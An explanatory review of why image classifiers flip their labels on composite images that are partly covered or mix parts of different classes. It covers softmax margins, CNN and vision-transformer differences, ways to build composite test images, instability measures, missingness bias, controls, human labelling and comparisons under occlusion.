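# Instability of image classifiers on composite images that combine parts of different classes

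## What composite images are and what a stable answer would be

An image classifier is a program that gives a photograph one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". A composite image is a photograph in which someone has covered a part or replaced it with material from another source. Classifiers that do well on ordinary photographs can change their answer abruptly on composites, sometimes to a label that fits nothing in the picture. These errors matter in practice because real objects are often partly hidden behind others. They also give clues about which parts of an image a classifier relies on.

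In an often-repeated example from *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) pasted a guitar onto a photograph of a monkey in the jungle. A deep network (a program that learns from labelled examples and processes an image in many layers) then labelled the monkey a human and the guitar a bird. When they pasted in a motorbike or a bicycle, the network also labelled the monkey a human, and it labelled the bicycle's handle a bird. The journal version appeared in 2018, so the network is old by present standards. Since it labelled more than one thing in the picture, it was presumably doing object detection, which means locating and labelling each object. Detectors of that period proposed regions of the image and then classified each region, so the example is relevant to classifiers too.

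According to the paper, the network relied on usual context. It had presumably never been trained on images of a monkey with a guitar, but it had been trained on images of people with musical instruments and birds in jungles. Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, put the same idea in terms of likelihood: a guitar's owner is more likely to be a human than a monkey, and a thing near a monkey in the jungle is more likely to be a bird than a guitar. Neither paper tests this explanation on the monkey image. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, ran a related test. They copied an object to another place in the same photograph, so that the detector faced no unfamiliar pairing of object types, and it still made errors, such as labelling a cow's foot near a television as a remote control. Unfamiliar pairings therefore can't explain all of these errors, but context may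 still contribute, since one would expect to find a remote control near a television.

Adding training images may not solve the problem, because the number of possible composites grows very fast. An object with ten parts, each either visible or hidden by one of five occluders (things that cover part of an object), has 6 to the power of 10, or about 60 million, possible patterns in a single pose. Yuille and Liu doubted that any data set could keep up. Yuille has since become more hopeful. In *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, Yuille and Kersten (2026) suggest that for some tasks, a network trained on a data set above a critical size works on almost all real-world images. They have in mind foundation models, which learn from enormous image collections and are then used for many tasks. Some recent systems still have trouble with inserted objects, however. *Can We Challenge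 Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes? (2025)* reports that Grounding DINO, a detector that takes a text prompt describing what to look for, kept missing a computer-generated robot in some areas of a street scene while finding it in others.

### From pixels to one label

To a computer, a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), in *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture, start with the simplest classifier, which computes class scores straight from those numbers:

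f(x, W) = Wx + b

Here x is the list of pixel values, W is a table of weights with one row for each class, and b holds one constant for each class. A deep network puts many layers before this step to turn the pixels into features, which are numbers that respond to patterns in the image. Early features respond to edges and colours, and later ones respond to larger patterns such as a wheel or an eye. The last layer computes the scores from the features.

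These raw scores are the logits. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest logit. Choosing a maximum gives a training procedure nothing smooth to adjust, as the lecture slides *Classification* (2025) explain, so a function called softmax first turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Li and colleagues use logits of 3.2 for cat, 5.1 for car and −1.7 for frog. Softmax gives car a probability of 0.87, cat 0.13 and frog about 0.001. The margin, which is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits, is 1.9. If an occluder lowered the car logit and raised the cat logit by only 1 each, the label would change to cat, with a probability of 0.52.

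Softmax probabilities always add up to one, so a composite that contains both a cat and a car can't get a high probability for each. The probabilities also depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit doesn't change them. As a result, strong evidence for two classes can produce the same output as weak evidence for both.

Networks also differ in how information passes from one region of the image to another. A convolutional neural network (CNN) builds features from small neighbourhoods first, then from larger ones. *Transformers*, an MIT textbook chapter, gives the example of a two-layer CNN in which each unit takes input from three neighbours. A unit in the second layer covers only five of the original inputs, so the network cannot compare input 1 with input 7. A third layer would make this possible. In real CNNs, distant pixels begin to interact only after several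 layers that also shrink the image, according to lecture slides from Georgia Tech.

The vision transformer (ViT), introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), cuts an image into square patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers. An attention layer computes three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with every token's key and applies softmax to get weights a_1 to a_N, which therefore depend on the image. It then computes the weighted sum of the values, Σ_j a_j v_j.

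Pasted pixels in one corner of a ViT's input can therefore alter the features of the opposite corner in the first attention layer. In a CNN the effect spreads outward layer by layer, but it can still reach far because a single late feature may depend on a large part of the image. The design alone does not show which kind of network is more stable, so experiments are needed. Yuille and Kersten write that transformers have replaced CNNs for most vision tasks, sometimes in hybrids of the two.

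### Five kinds of composite

Composites differ in what they remove from the original object and what they add. The host class is the class of the original image, and the donor class is the class that an inserted part comes from.

| Kind | Example, starting from a photograph of a dog | What remains visible |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mask | A grey rectangle covers the head | The rest of the dog |
| Unrelated occluder | A cut-out guitar covers the head | The rest of the dog and a guitar |
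| Foreign patch | A square from a cat photograph replaces a square of the dog | Most of the dog and an arbitrary piece of cat |
| Swapped part | A cat's head takes the place of the dog's head | A dog's body with a cat's head where a head belongs |
| Rearranged parts | The dog's head, legs and tail change places | All of the dog, in the wrong layout |

These kinds overlap a little. In *Deep Compositional Networks*, Yuille (2019) tested networks with white areas, noise, textures and whole objects as occluders. The first three count as plain masks because they hide part of the object without showing another one, though a texture can look like fur. A plain mask isn't quite neutral either. Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect that the abrupt edges around pasted material are unfamiliar to a network trained on natural photographs, and a grey rectangle has such edges too.

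An unrelated occluder may also belong to one of the classifier's classes. If "guitar" is a possible label, it is a defensible answer for a monkey behind a guitar, at least when the classifier can give only one label. Wang and colleagues avoided part of this problem in their test set of partly hidden vehicles. They covered between 20 and 80 per cent of each vehicle with cut-out objects but never used other vehicles as occluders, so no car was hidden behind a bus. Foreign patches and swapped parts introduce a competing class on purpose, which makes the test harder and the right answer harder to state.

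### When a changed answer is a failure

A flip is a change in the predicted class after someone has altered the image, and it is not always a mistake. Suppose a picture shows a dog to the left of a vertical line and a cat to the right, and the line moves slowly across until the all-dog picture has become all cat. A classifier that gets both ends right and can give only one label has to flip somewhere in between, and around the middle no single label is right. Instability is a flip, or a large swing in confidence, that is out of proportion to the change in what the image shows. Testing for it requires a numerical definition of "out of proportion", but four outcomes are fairly clear failures even without one.

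The plainest case is a third class, neither host nor donor. A classifier can reasonably waver between "dog" and "cat", but weighing one against the other cannot produce "zebra". Rosenfeld and colleagues found a partly visible cat that the detector YOLOv3 labeled a zebra. The label stayed "zebra" when they set every pixel outside the cat's bounding box (the rectangle around a detected object) to zero. It changed to "cat" when they also zeroed the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat. Adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog". These edits left the cat's own pixels unchanged, so the pixels around it affected its label, both inside and outside the box, though this is only one image.

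Confidence can also change sharply while the object stays the same. Rosenfeld and colleagues cut an elephant out of one photograph and moved it around a picture of a living room. The detector found the elephant at some positions, missed it at others, and reported a chair at one. The elephant's pixels were identical each time, and only its surroundings changed.

A change of a few pixels can flip the label. Rosenfeld and colleagues report that shifting a pasted object slightly can change how the network labels it. They suspect pooling, the step in which a network summarises neighbouring positions and loses some detail about where things are. They found these changes by moving the object across the picture in steps, without searching for the worst case as people do when they craft adversarial examples (images altered on purpose, often invisibly, to cause an error). However, a few pixels can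 tip any classifier that is near a tie between two classes, so such a flip is evidence of a fault only where the image plainly favours one class.

The remaining failure occurs when a small foreign patch overrides a mostly visible object. Rosenfeld and colleagues measured a similar effect on 29 images. They matched the detections before and after each insertion by class and position, and counted a location as affected if the average overlap fell below 0.5. By that measure, the inserted object disturbed the detection of the original objects at 20.6 per cent of locations. Where it covered none of them, the figure was 4.5 per cent. Unlike plain classifiers, detectors delete overlapping detections in a final step, and one deletion can set off others some distance away. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a single-label classifier would fail, but they show that an object can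 lose its label while fully visible.

### Three standards for a good answer

What a classifier ought to answer depends on what its errors cost. Yuille and Kersten set this out with Bayes decision theory, a theory of choice under uncertainty. Write I for the image, W for the truth about it, α(I) for the answer and L for the loss when the answer meets the truth. The best answer is the one with the lowest expected loss:

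R(α | I) = Σ_W L(W, α(I)) p(W | I)

If all errors are equally bad, this means choosing the most probable class. In most uses some errors are worse than others, and at least three standards are reasonable.

Keeping the host class is the right standard when the covering is accidental and the object behind it is what matters. A car's camera should recognise a pedestrian carrying a large box, and a wildlife camera should count a deer behind a branch. This standard applies to most plain masks and unrelated occluders, and to foreign patches that leave the object easy to recognise.

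A photo search program, by contrast, should report both classes, because someone looking for guitars and someone looking for monkeys both want the picture of the monkey with the guitar. Softmax is poorly suited to this because its probabilities sum to one, so a higher probability for one class leaves less for the others. *Classification* also describes an older method, which trains one yes-or-no classifier for each class against all the rest. The slides use it to pick the single best class, but a program could instead report every class that passes a threshold.

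Abstaining, which means giving no label and possibly passing the image to a person, suits uses where a wrong label does serious harm and a delay does little, such as reading medical scans. If a wrong label has a loss of 1, a right one 0 and an abstention c, the formula gives naming the top class an expected loss of 1 − p_max, where p_max is that class's probability. The program should abstain whenever this exceeds c. With c at 0.2, it would answer "car" in the example above, where the expected loss is 0.13, and would abstain after the flip to "cat", where the loss is 0.48. The rule depends on accurate probabilities, which are least trustworthy on composites. If the network gave a wrong third class a probability of 0.95, the program would name that class instead of abstaining. The loss from abstaining also varies by use, and is higher in a moving car, which cannot wait for a person to check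 the image.

A dog's body with a cat's head is the hardest case, and insisting on "dog" would be arbitrary. Reporting both classes or abstaining seems better. For other composites, human judgement can roughly separate classifier failures from reasonable disagreement. Yuille and Liu cite experiments suggesting that people can name what an image shows without more context if it is larger than a critical size, which varies with the content. If people still agree on the host class after the alteration, a classifier that no longer predicts it has failed. A test that accepts only one label will count some sensible answers as errors when people disagree about the image.

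## How to build composite test images and measure instability

Since some composites have no single right label, a test of instability works by comparison. The tester alters the same photograph in several ways, changing one thing at a time, and compares the classifier's answers. The ingredients are a host image x_A, a donor image x_B and a mask M, which is a grid of zeros and ones the size of the image, with ones where the donor's pixels go. Lee, Bargal and colleagues (2023), in *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing*, write the composite as

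x̃ = (1 − M) ⊙ x_A + M ⊙ x_B

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. If x_B is plain grey, the formula gives a plain mask, so one program can make both the composites and most of the controls.

### Choosing the host and the donor

Testers often keep only hosts that the classifier labels correctly, because otherwise there is no correct label to lose. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2021) did this in *To What Extent Do DNN-based Image Classification Models Make Unreliable Inferences?* Comparing several networks requires the same hosts for all of them. One test in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) used 644 images that every network classified correctly. Keeping only correctly classified hosts excludes difficult photographs, on which flip rates may well be higher.

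Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, filtered more strictly, keeping only pairs in which removing a visual cue lowered the logit of the predicted class by a set amount. This filter suits their purpose of tracing how a cue affects a network, but it would inflate an estimate of how often classifiers are unstable.

To study only the effect of covering part of an image, the tester should use donor objects from classes outside the classifier's labels, as Lee and colleagues did in one of their data sets (SMD). To study competition between classes, the donor object has to belong to one of the labels, and the classifier should also recognise the whole donor image.

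The similarity of the two classes also matters. In *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity*, Liao and Chen placed objects on new backgrounds and arranged the results by how far each new picture was in meaning from the original. Four classifiers with the same average and worst-case accuracy showed different patterns. It therefore seems sensible to build composites with both similar donors (a wolf for a dog) and dissimilar ones (a truck), and to report their results separately.

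### Choosing the region and the fill

Random grid cells are the easiest regions to select automatically. Lee and colleagues divided each image into a 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 grid and replaced randomly chosen cells. This method needs no annotation and fixes the replaced fraction exactly. However, real occluders aren't scattered squares, and a small square of a cat may show nothing recognisable.

A single rectangular mask hides one connected area. *CutMix* (2019) tested occlusion by covering either a central square or everything outside it, with the square's side ranging from 0 to 224 pixels. Photographers tend to put the object in the middle, so covering the square mostly hides the object, while covering the rest mostly hides its surroundings. Irregular connected shapes, like the training masks in *FMix* (2020), allow many more possible masks than squares do.

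Making a dog with a cat's head requires segmenting the head, which means cutting it out along its outline. This takes annotation or a segmentation program, and the outline itself can reveal information. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) found a related leak in ImageNet-9, their set of nine broad classes drawn from the large labelled photograph collection ImageNet. A network trained only on objects against black backgrounds scored about 23 per cent on pictures with the object removed, where guessing gives 11 per cent. They attributed this to the size of the removed box, which hints at the size of the object.

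Tian and colleagues argue for filling the removed region with plain colours because these add few features of their own. If another object fills the region, a changed answer may come from what the tester removed or from what the tester added. But real occluders also add features, and Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) found in *OASIC* that foliage and rubble reduced accuracy more than grey masks did. A test with only grey masks would therefore probably underestimate the effect of a bush.

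Opinions differ on inpainting, in which a program fills the hole with plausible content. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls it a good candidate for erasing information, along with blurring. Tian and colleagues tried it and found that a removed pitcher remained partly visible. Xiao and colleagues avoided it because a program might learn to fill a hole in a flower with an insect. Liao and Chen found that a generative program put fish in the sea when "fish" was one of the labels. They used simple pasting instead and smoothed the edges with a blending method. Newer programs may erase objects more cleanly, but a plausible fill often contains a likely object, so better image quality won't solve the problem of unwanted objects.

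### Varying the replaced fraction

A mask over 25 per cent of the image, or 49 of the 196 cells on a 14 by 14 grid, can hide all of a small bird or none of it. If an outline of the object is available, the tester should therefore record how much of the object is replaced, as well as how much of the image. Larger masks should contain the smaller ones, so that each step only adds hidden area. If the tester draws new cells at every step, the classifier's answer may change simply because a different part is hidden.

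At every step, the tester should save the logits for all classes, not just the predicted label. Wang and Lu point out that a cue can substantially influence a prediction without changing the label. Saved logits also let the tester calculate new measures later without rerunning the classifier.

### Measures

Let a_i be the host class of composite i, d_i its donor class, and ŷ_i(r) the predicted class when a fraction r has been replaced. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For n composites, the four basic rates are:

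- Accuracy: A(r) = (1/n) Σ_i 1[ŷ_i(r) = a_i]
- Flip rate: F(r) = (1/n) Σ_i 1[ŷ_i(r) ≠ ŷ_i(0)]
- Donor-following rate: D(r) = (1/n) Σ_i 1[ŷ_i(r) = d_i]
- Third-class rate: T(r) = (1/n) Σ_i 1[ŷ_i(r) ≠ a_i and ŷ_i(r) ≠ d_i]

If the host and donor classes differ, A, D and T add up to 1. If the classifier also classified every unaltered host correctly, the flip rate is D + T. Here "accuracy" only means predicting the host class, which is not always the best label for the composite.

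Gijzen and colleagues summarise accuracy at increasing levels of occlusion by the area under the curve. With straight lines between the tested fractions r_0, r_1 and so on, the area is

AUC = Σ_k (r_{k+1} − r_k) × (A(r_k) + A(r_{k+1})) / 2

The curve should appear alongside its area, because different curves can have the same area. Suppose one network has accuracies of 100, 80, 40 and 20 per cent at replaced fractions of 0, 25, 50 and 75 per cent, and another has 100, 60, 60 and 20. Both areas are 0.45, but the second network's accuracy falls twice as far over the first step.

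The donor-following rate also depends on whether the tester averages over donors or searches for the worst one. An average over random donors shows how often the classifier fails, while a search shows how it can fail. Xiao and colleagues calculated a similar rate for backgrounds, which they call the attack success rate. The most misleading insect background made a network classify 52 per cent of the non-insect objects as insects. For 87.5 per cent of objects, at least one background made the network predict that background's class.

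Margins can reveal instability before any label flips. The ordinary margin is never negative, so it can't show which side of a flip the classifier is on. A signed version, the host margin, solves this by always starting from the host class:

m_i(r) = z_a − max_{j≠a} z_j

Δm_i(r) = m_i(r) − m_i(0)

Here z_a is the host's logit. In the earlier example, where an occluder lowered the car's logit by 1 and raised the cat's by 1, the host margin falls from 1.9 to −0.1, a change of −2.0. Wang and Lu instead use the change in a single logit. This is simpler, but a uniform drop in all logits would look like lost evidence even though the probabilities don't change.

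Tian and colleagues use the gap between probabilities, which hardly changes when the classifier is very confident. With two classes, halving a logit margin from 10 to 5 lowers the probability gap only from 0.9999 to 0.987.

### Missingness bias

A blank fill can push the prediction toward particular classes. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this missingness bias. They blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in 10,000 ImageNet photographs and classified the results with ResNet-50, a widely used CNN. When half of each photograph was blacked out, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, carton and crossword puzzle, which the black squares somewhat resemble.

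The lost pixels alone can't explain this, because the predictions flipped quickly even when the researchers removed the least important squares first. Other fills, including the data set's average colour and random colours, had similar effects. Blurring reduced the bias but didn't remove all the information, since the class of a fully blurred image was often still recognisable. Very large squares also produced less bias than small ones.

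A ViT kept its original answers much longer. The comparison was uneven, because Jain and colleagues deleted the ViT's tokens for the hidden squares, which isn't possible with a CNN. When they blacked out the pixels for the ViT too, it still did better than ResNet-50, though not as well as with deleted tokens.

ViTs are not immune, however. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a ViT trained to find brain tumours that changed its answer to "healthy" when black squares covered irrelevant areas and the tumour was still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class k before masking (p_k) and after it (q_k):

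B = Σ_k q_k log(q_k / p_k)

If a classifier labelled half of all scans "tumour" before masking and only a fifth afterwards, B would be 0.19. B is zero when the label frequencies don't change. However, flips in opposite directions can cancel out, so a low B doesn't mean that individual predictions are stable. Sridhar and colleagues found that the bias depends strongly on the fraction of the image that is masked. They reduced it with a linear correction, Wz + b, fitted so that the prediction on a masked image matched the one on the original. The corrected system is in effect a different classifier, so an instability test should also report the uncorrected results.

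### Controls

The first control to run is a grey mask on the same host image, with the same size and position as the foreign patch, so that both hide the same pixels. This mask is not a neutral baseline because of missingness bias: the grey fill can itself flip the prediction. A second grey mask of the same size, placed on the background, gives a rough idea of how many flips the fill causes, though it also hides some context.

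The next control is a patch from another image of the host class, ideally showing the same part, such as another dog's head in place of the original. Xiao and colleagues did this for backgrounds, comparing accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from the same class with accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from random classes. Both kinds of image contain rough edges and traces of the old background, so the same-class version controls for them.

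Including same-class backgrounds as a control can change the conclusion. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet scored 96.2 per cent on the original pictures, 82.3 with same-class backgrounds and 76.3 with random ones. Another ResNet-50, trained only on the nine broad classes, scored 96.3, 89.9 and 75.6. Both lost about 20 points between the original pictures and the random backgrounds, but the class of the new background accounted for 6.0 of those points in the first network and 14.3 in the second.

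A seam control adds a visible edge to an image while keeping its content. Pasting a region back where it came from changes nothing, so the tester has to shift it by a pixel or two, or brighten it slightly, to make the border visible. If the composites were blended or resized, the control should be too. Wang and Lu discarded pairs with conspicuous editing artefacts. Whoever does this should not know the classifier's output.

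Even careful composites may not resemble real occlusion. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition* (2024) uses the Friedman test, a statistical test on rankings, to check whether models rank differently on real and synthetic occlusions. If the rankings match, composites can help someone choose a model even when accuracy on them differs from accuracy on real occlusion.

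### How people label mixed images

Human labels show which composites are inherently ambiguous. The largest relevant experiment used a different kind of mixture called mixup, which blends two whole images like a double exposure. In *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) showed 81 people a total of 2,070 blends made from small pictures of animals and vehicles. Participants knew which two classes were in each blend and estimated their proportions.

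On average, people placed the halfway point correctly, but their estimates followed an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. Estimates for individual blends could be far off. People rated one equal blend of a bird and a cat as 99 per cent bird, and one of a car and a bird as 87 per cent car. Their average confidence fell from 0.79 for blends close to one of the originals to 0.63 for equal blends.

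This counts against labelling a composite by area, where a picture is labelled 25 per cent "cat" if a quarter of its pixels come from a cat. Area labels are probably even less suitable for pasted parts, because people recognise a cat more easily from its face than from an equal area of fur. However, Collins and colleagues did not test pasted parts, and their pictures had such low resolution that some were ambiguous before blending.

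In a small follow-up, eight people could name any class, and 38.3 per cent of the probability in their labels went to classes in neither source image. Some of this comes from the scoring, which spread a share of the probability over every class a participant had not ruled out. But people do sometimes see a third thing in a blurry mixture, so a classifier that names a third class is clearly at fault only if people don't name that class too.

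For a composite test, several people should label each image without knowing how it was made, and they should be able to name two classes or none. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition* excludes participants whose results lie more than 1.5 interquartile ranges outside the middle half of the group. This is a reasonable way to remove careless participants, but discarding individual labels this way would be a mistake, because the tester wants to find disagreement about an image.

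### Metamorphic testing

Another approach avoids labelling the composites at all. Metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering, checks whether a program's outputs for related inputs fit together. Someone testing a sine function may not know the right value for some x, but can check that sin(π + x) = −sin(x). Tian and colleagues apply two such rules to classifiers:

1. If the tester covers the object and leaves the background, the label should change or the classifier should become less certain.
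2. If the tester covers the background and leaves the object, the label should stay the same.

They made three versions of each test image, using black, grey and white, and flagged a prediction if it broke a rule with at least two of the colours. They inspected the flagged predictions by hand and found that, for classifiers that give one label, 64.1 per cent of the flags from the first rule and 96.4 per cent of those from the second were justified. They attribute most of the false alarms to poor annotations in the data sets. In tests of 18 networks on ImageNet, each network gave thousands of correct answers that broke a rule, so it had apparently relied on something other than the object.

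Pictures with small objects broke the rules more often. When the object is small, the second rule requires a blank fill over nearly the whole picture, so missingness bias may explain some of these violations. A majority vote among three colours only partly protects against this, because Jain and colleagues found similar bias with several fills.

The same method works for patches from other images. Pasting a piece of a cat onto the background of a dog image should not change the label "dog", and neither should replacing the dog's ear with another dog's ear. Replacing the whole dog with a cat should change the label. These rules can be applied without deciding how to label ambiguous composites, such as a dog with a cat's head.

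### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. A tester takes 1,000 hosts that a classifier labels correctly and replaces 25 per cent of each image in three ways, always in the same place. The label flips for 12 per cent of hosts with grey masks, 15 per cent with same-class patches and 30 per cent with donor patches. An approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for a rate p, which is a range that would include the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the test, is

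p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a difference between two rates, the two p(1 − p)/n terms are added under the root.

| Rate or difference | Estimate | 95% interval | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey mask | 12% | 10.0 to 14.0% | Lost host pixels and missingness bias |
| Same-class patch | 15% | 12.8 to 17.2% | Lost host pixels, seams and mismatched details |
| Donor patch | 30% | 27.2 to 32.8% | The same, plus content from a competing class |
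| Same-class minus grey | 3 points | 0.0 to 6.0 points | Net effect of foreign content in place of a blank |
| Donor minus same-class | 15 points | 11.4 to 18.6 points | Mainly the class of the inserted content |

The 15-point difference is the most useful result because both kinds of patch hide the same pixels and leave a seam. Some of the difference may still come from the seam rather than the class, since dog fur blends into a dog better than a piece of truck does and so leaves a less visible seam. A seam control with a stronger edge would show how much this matters.

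The 3-point difference is harder to interpret because a same-class patch has opposing effects. It adds a seam, but it also supplies evidence for the right class and avoids the bias of a grey fill. A small difference therefore doesn't mean each effect is small.

The intervals for the differences are calculated as if the three sets of images were unrelated, although they share the same hosts. Suppose that 90 hosts flipped with both the grey mask and the same-class patch. Then 60 flipped only with the patch and 30 only with the mask, and accounting for this pairing narrows the interval for the 3-point difference to between 1.1 and 4.9 points. If the tester had made the 1,000 composites in each condition from only 100 hosts, results from the same host would tend to be similar, and the intervals in the table would be too narrow.

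Finally, the 300 flips with donor patches need to be split by the new predicted class. If 210 went to the donor class and 90 to other classes, the donor-following rate would be 21 per cent and the third-class rate 9 per cent. Human labels could then show how many of the 210 were reasonable answers.

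## What happens when part of an object is covered

A plain mask adds no second class, so competition from a donor image can't explain a changed prediction. Either the mask hid evidence that any classifier would need, or the classifier made poor use of the pixels that remained. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these causes, because even an ideal classifier would fail on an object that is almost entirely hidden. Researchers therefore often compare classifiers with people, whose accuracy gives a rough idea of how much information is left.

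### Early comparisons

In *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* (2019), Zhu, Tang and colleagues used 500 pictures of partly hidden vehicles from a set made by Wang and colleagues. Each picture showed an aeroplane, bicycle, bus, car or motorbike behind two to four pasted objects, such as animals or furniture. In 77 per cent of the pictures, these objects hid 60 to 80 per cent of the vehicle.

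Three standard CNNs learned five classes of vehicle from unobstructed examples only. The best of them, VGG16, classified 94.7 per cent of the pictures correctly without occluders and 62.6 per cent with them. ResNet-18 fell from 90.1 to 54.0 per cent. People classified 93.3 per cent correctly with the occluders.

The human score is probably too high. The 25 participants had unlimited time and could type any name they liked, and the researchers excluded 5,359 of about 25,000 answers because they fitted none of the five classes or more than one. Counting all of those as wrong would lower the score to about 73 per cent, which is still higher than the networks scored. But counting them that way would be too harsh, because the participants didn't know what the classes were, while the networks only had to choose among the five.

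Zhu and colleagues also tested a Hopfield network, which stores patterns and pulls an incomplete pattern towards a stored one. It raised the accuracy of the CNN AlexNet on masked pictures from 40.9 to 46.8 per cent, but lowered accuracy on vehicles behind real objects from 48.6 to 46.0 per cent. One explanation they offer is that a mask mostly suppresses features, while a real occluder also activates misleading ones. A cat in front of a car, for example, activates features that respond to fur.

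The best-known claim about ViTs and occlusion comes from tests that masked parts of images. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) divided each image into a 14 by 14 grid and removed some of the squares. With half of the image removed, DeiT-S, a small ViT, still classified 70 per cent of images correctly. ResNet-50, a CNN of about the same size, classified 0.1 per cent correctly, the same as guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

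Missingness bias, which Jain and colleagues found in the same network, probably explains much of the low score. Lost information can't explain a score that low, because another network does well on the same pictures.

The advantage seems to carry over to models that answer questions about pictures, most of which use a ViT to process the image. *Intriguing Properties of Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) reports that these models perform relatively well when patches are blanked out.

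### Minimal images

Cropping an image covers the object from the edges inward. In 2016, Ullman and colleagues used crops to find out how little of an object people need to see to recognise it. They showed participants a whole object, and if at least half recognised it, the researchers tested slightly smaller crops. A minimal image is a crop that people recognise even though they don't recognise any smaller version of it.

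*On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch* (Fonaryov and Lindenbaum, 2020) describes a study in which each step reduced either the size or the resolution of an image crop by 20 per cent. Human accuracy fell sharply between a minimal image and its reduced versions. Neural networks showed no such sharp fall on the same crops and could not recognise even the minimal images.

Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for windows on which networks do fail suddenly. They used 500 ImageNet photographs and three CNNs: VGG-16, Inception and ResNet. Each network classified every possible square window of a given size, enlarged to the size of the network's usual input. The search took about five minutes per photograph on eight graphics processors. They then compared each window with slightly different ones:

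- In a shift, the window moves by one pixel, so it loses a row or column of pixels on one side and gains one on the other.
- In a shrink, the window's side becomes two pixels shorter and the window stays within its old borders.

They called a window fragile if at least one such change made a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. An answer counted as right if the true class was among the network's top five guesses, so these reversals are not quite the same as changes in the top label.

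For ResNet, the most fragile of the three, shrinking reversed the result for almost 2 per cent of windows whose side was 80 per cent of the image's shorter side, and for almost 8 per cent of windows whose side was 20 per cent of it. The smaller windows were about four times as likely to be fragile, but two pixels are also four times as large a share of their side. Under a stricter definition, in which every possible shrink had to reverse the result, about 0.4 per cent of the small windows were fragile. Smaller windows were also more often fragile to one-pixel shifts.

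Srivastava and colleagues repeated the test with windows that were already the right size for the network and got the same results, so enlarging the windows did not cause the effect.

#### Why this is not ordinary sensitivity to shifts

Researchers already knew that a CNN's classification of an object can change when the object moves slightly. Srivastava and colleagues used pooling to test whether fragile windows were the same problem. A max-pooling layer keeps only the strongest response of each feature within a region. If the region is the whole image, the feature's position makes almost no difference.

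They trained small CNNs on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, and varied the size of the pooling regions. Then they ran two tests:

1. They placed a shrunken photograph, 12 pixels wide, on a black background and moved it by one pixel. The content stayed the same and only its position changed. With small pooling regions, about 75 per cent of these moves could change the label. With the largest, only about 10 per cent could.
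2. They moved a 12-pixel window across the original photograph by one pixel. This changed the content slightly, because one strip of pixels left the window and another entered. Larger pooling regions reduced the number of fragile windows by only about 10 per cent, and about 65 per cent of windows remained fragile.

Pooling removed most of the sensitivity to position but little of the sensitivity to what was visible at the edge. The evidence that these two effects are separate is convincing for these networks, but the rates are not typical of larger images, because a one-pixel strip is a twelfth of the 12-pixel window. The study did not test vision transformers.

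Adding small crops to the training data, or using standard methods against overfitting, also made fragile windows less common without eliminating them.

#### Are people equally fragile?

Srivastava and colleagues showed 40 of the networks' fragile windows to one group of 20 people and the slightly altered versions to another. Human accuracy differed by 14.5 per cent on average between the two versions, while the networks' confidence differed by 56 per cent. Some of this contrast comes from selecting only pairs on which a network had failed. A fair test would also include pairs on which people fail, such as Ullman's minimal images, where the networks' accuracy changes only gradually.

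Six of Ullman's original photographs had an average of 13.4 minimal images for networks and 5.3 for people. These counts are hard to compare because the search for networks covered every window and the search for people did not. The locations are more informative. Human minimal images were centred on meaningful parts, such as an eagle's head or wing, while those of the networks often contained mostly background. The two sets overlapped by less than 6 per cent. People failed after a reduction of 20 per cent, while networks failed after a loss of two pixels, which people could hardly see.

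Fonaryov and Lindenbaum found sudden drops in confidence with a different method. They trained a separate CNN for each of 16 patch sizes and let it base its answer on the most informative patch it could find. As the patch shrank in steps of two pixels, confidence in the right class fell by more than 0.5 in a single step for 3,492 of 5,000 pictures. Differences between the separately trained networks may account for part of these drops. Softmax also exaggerates changes near a tie, so confidence can drop sharply without an equally sharp loss of evidence. With two classes, if the host class's logit goes from 1.5 above the other's to 1.5 below it, the host's probability falls from 0.82 to 0.18.

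### Real occluders

Pasted objects and cropped windows are convenient but look different from everyday occlusion. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*, by Kassaw and colleagues, uses 88,000 pictures of 23 classes, taken from videos in which objects pass behind one another. The researchers fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet, using only the unoccluded pictures.

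For a comparison with people, they chose 184 fairly large and sharp pictures at each of three levels of occlusion. Twenty participants labelled 200 pictures each, and the researchers excluded the two who did worst relative to others on the same pictures. Accuracy was as follows:

| | Nothing hidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
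| Swin-B, trained with mixup | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| DeiT-B | 84.2% | 78.3% | 72.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% |
| VGG-16 | 75.5% | 67.4% | 55.4% |

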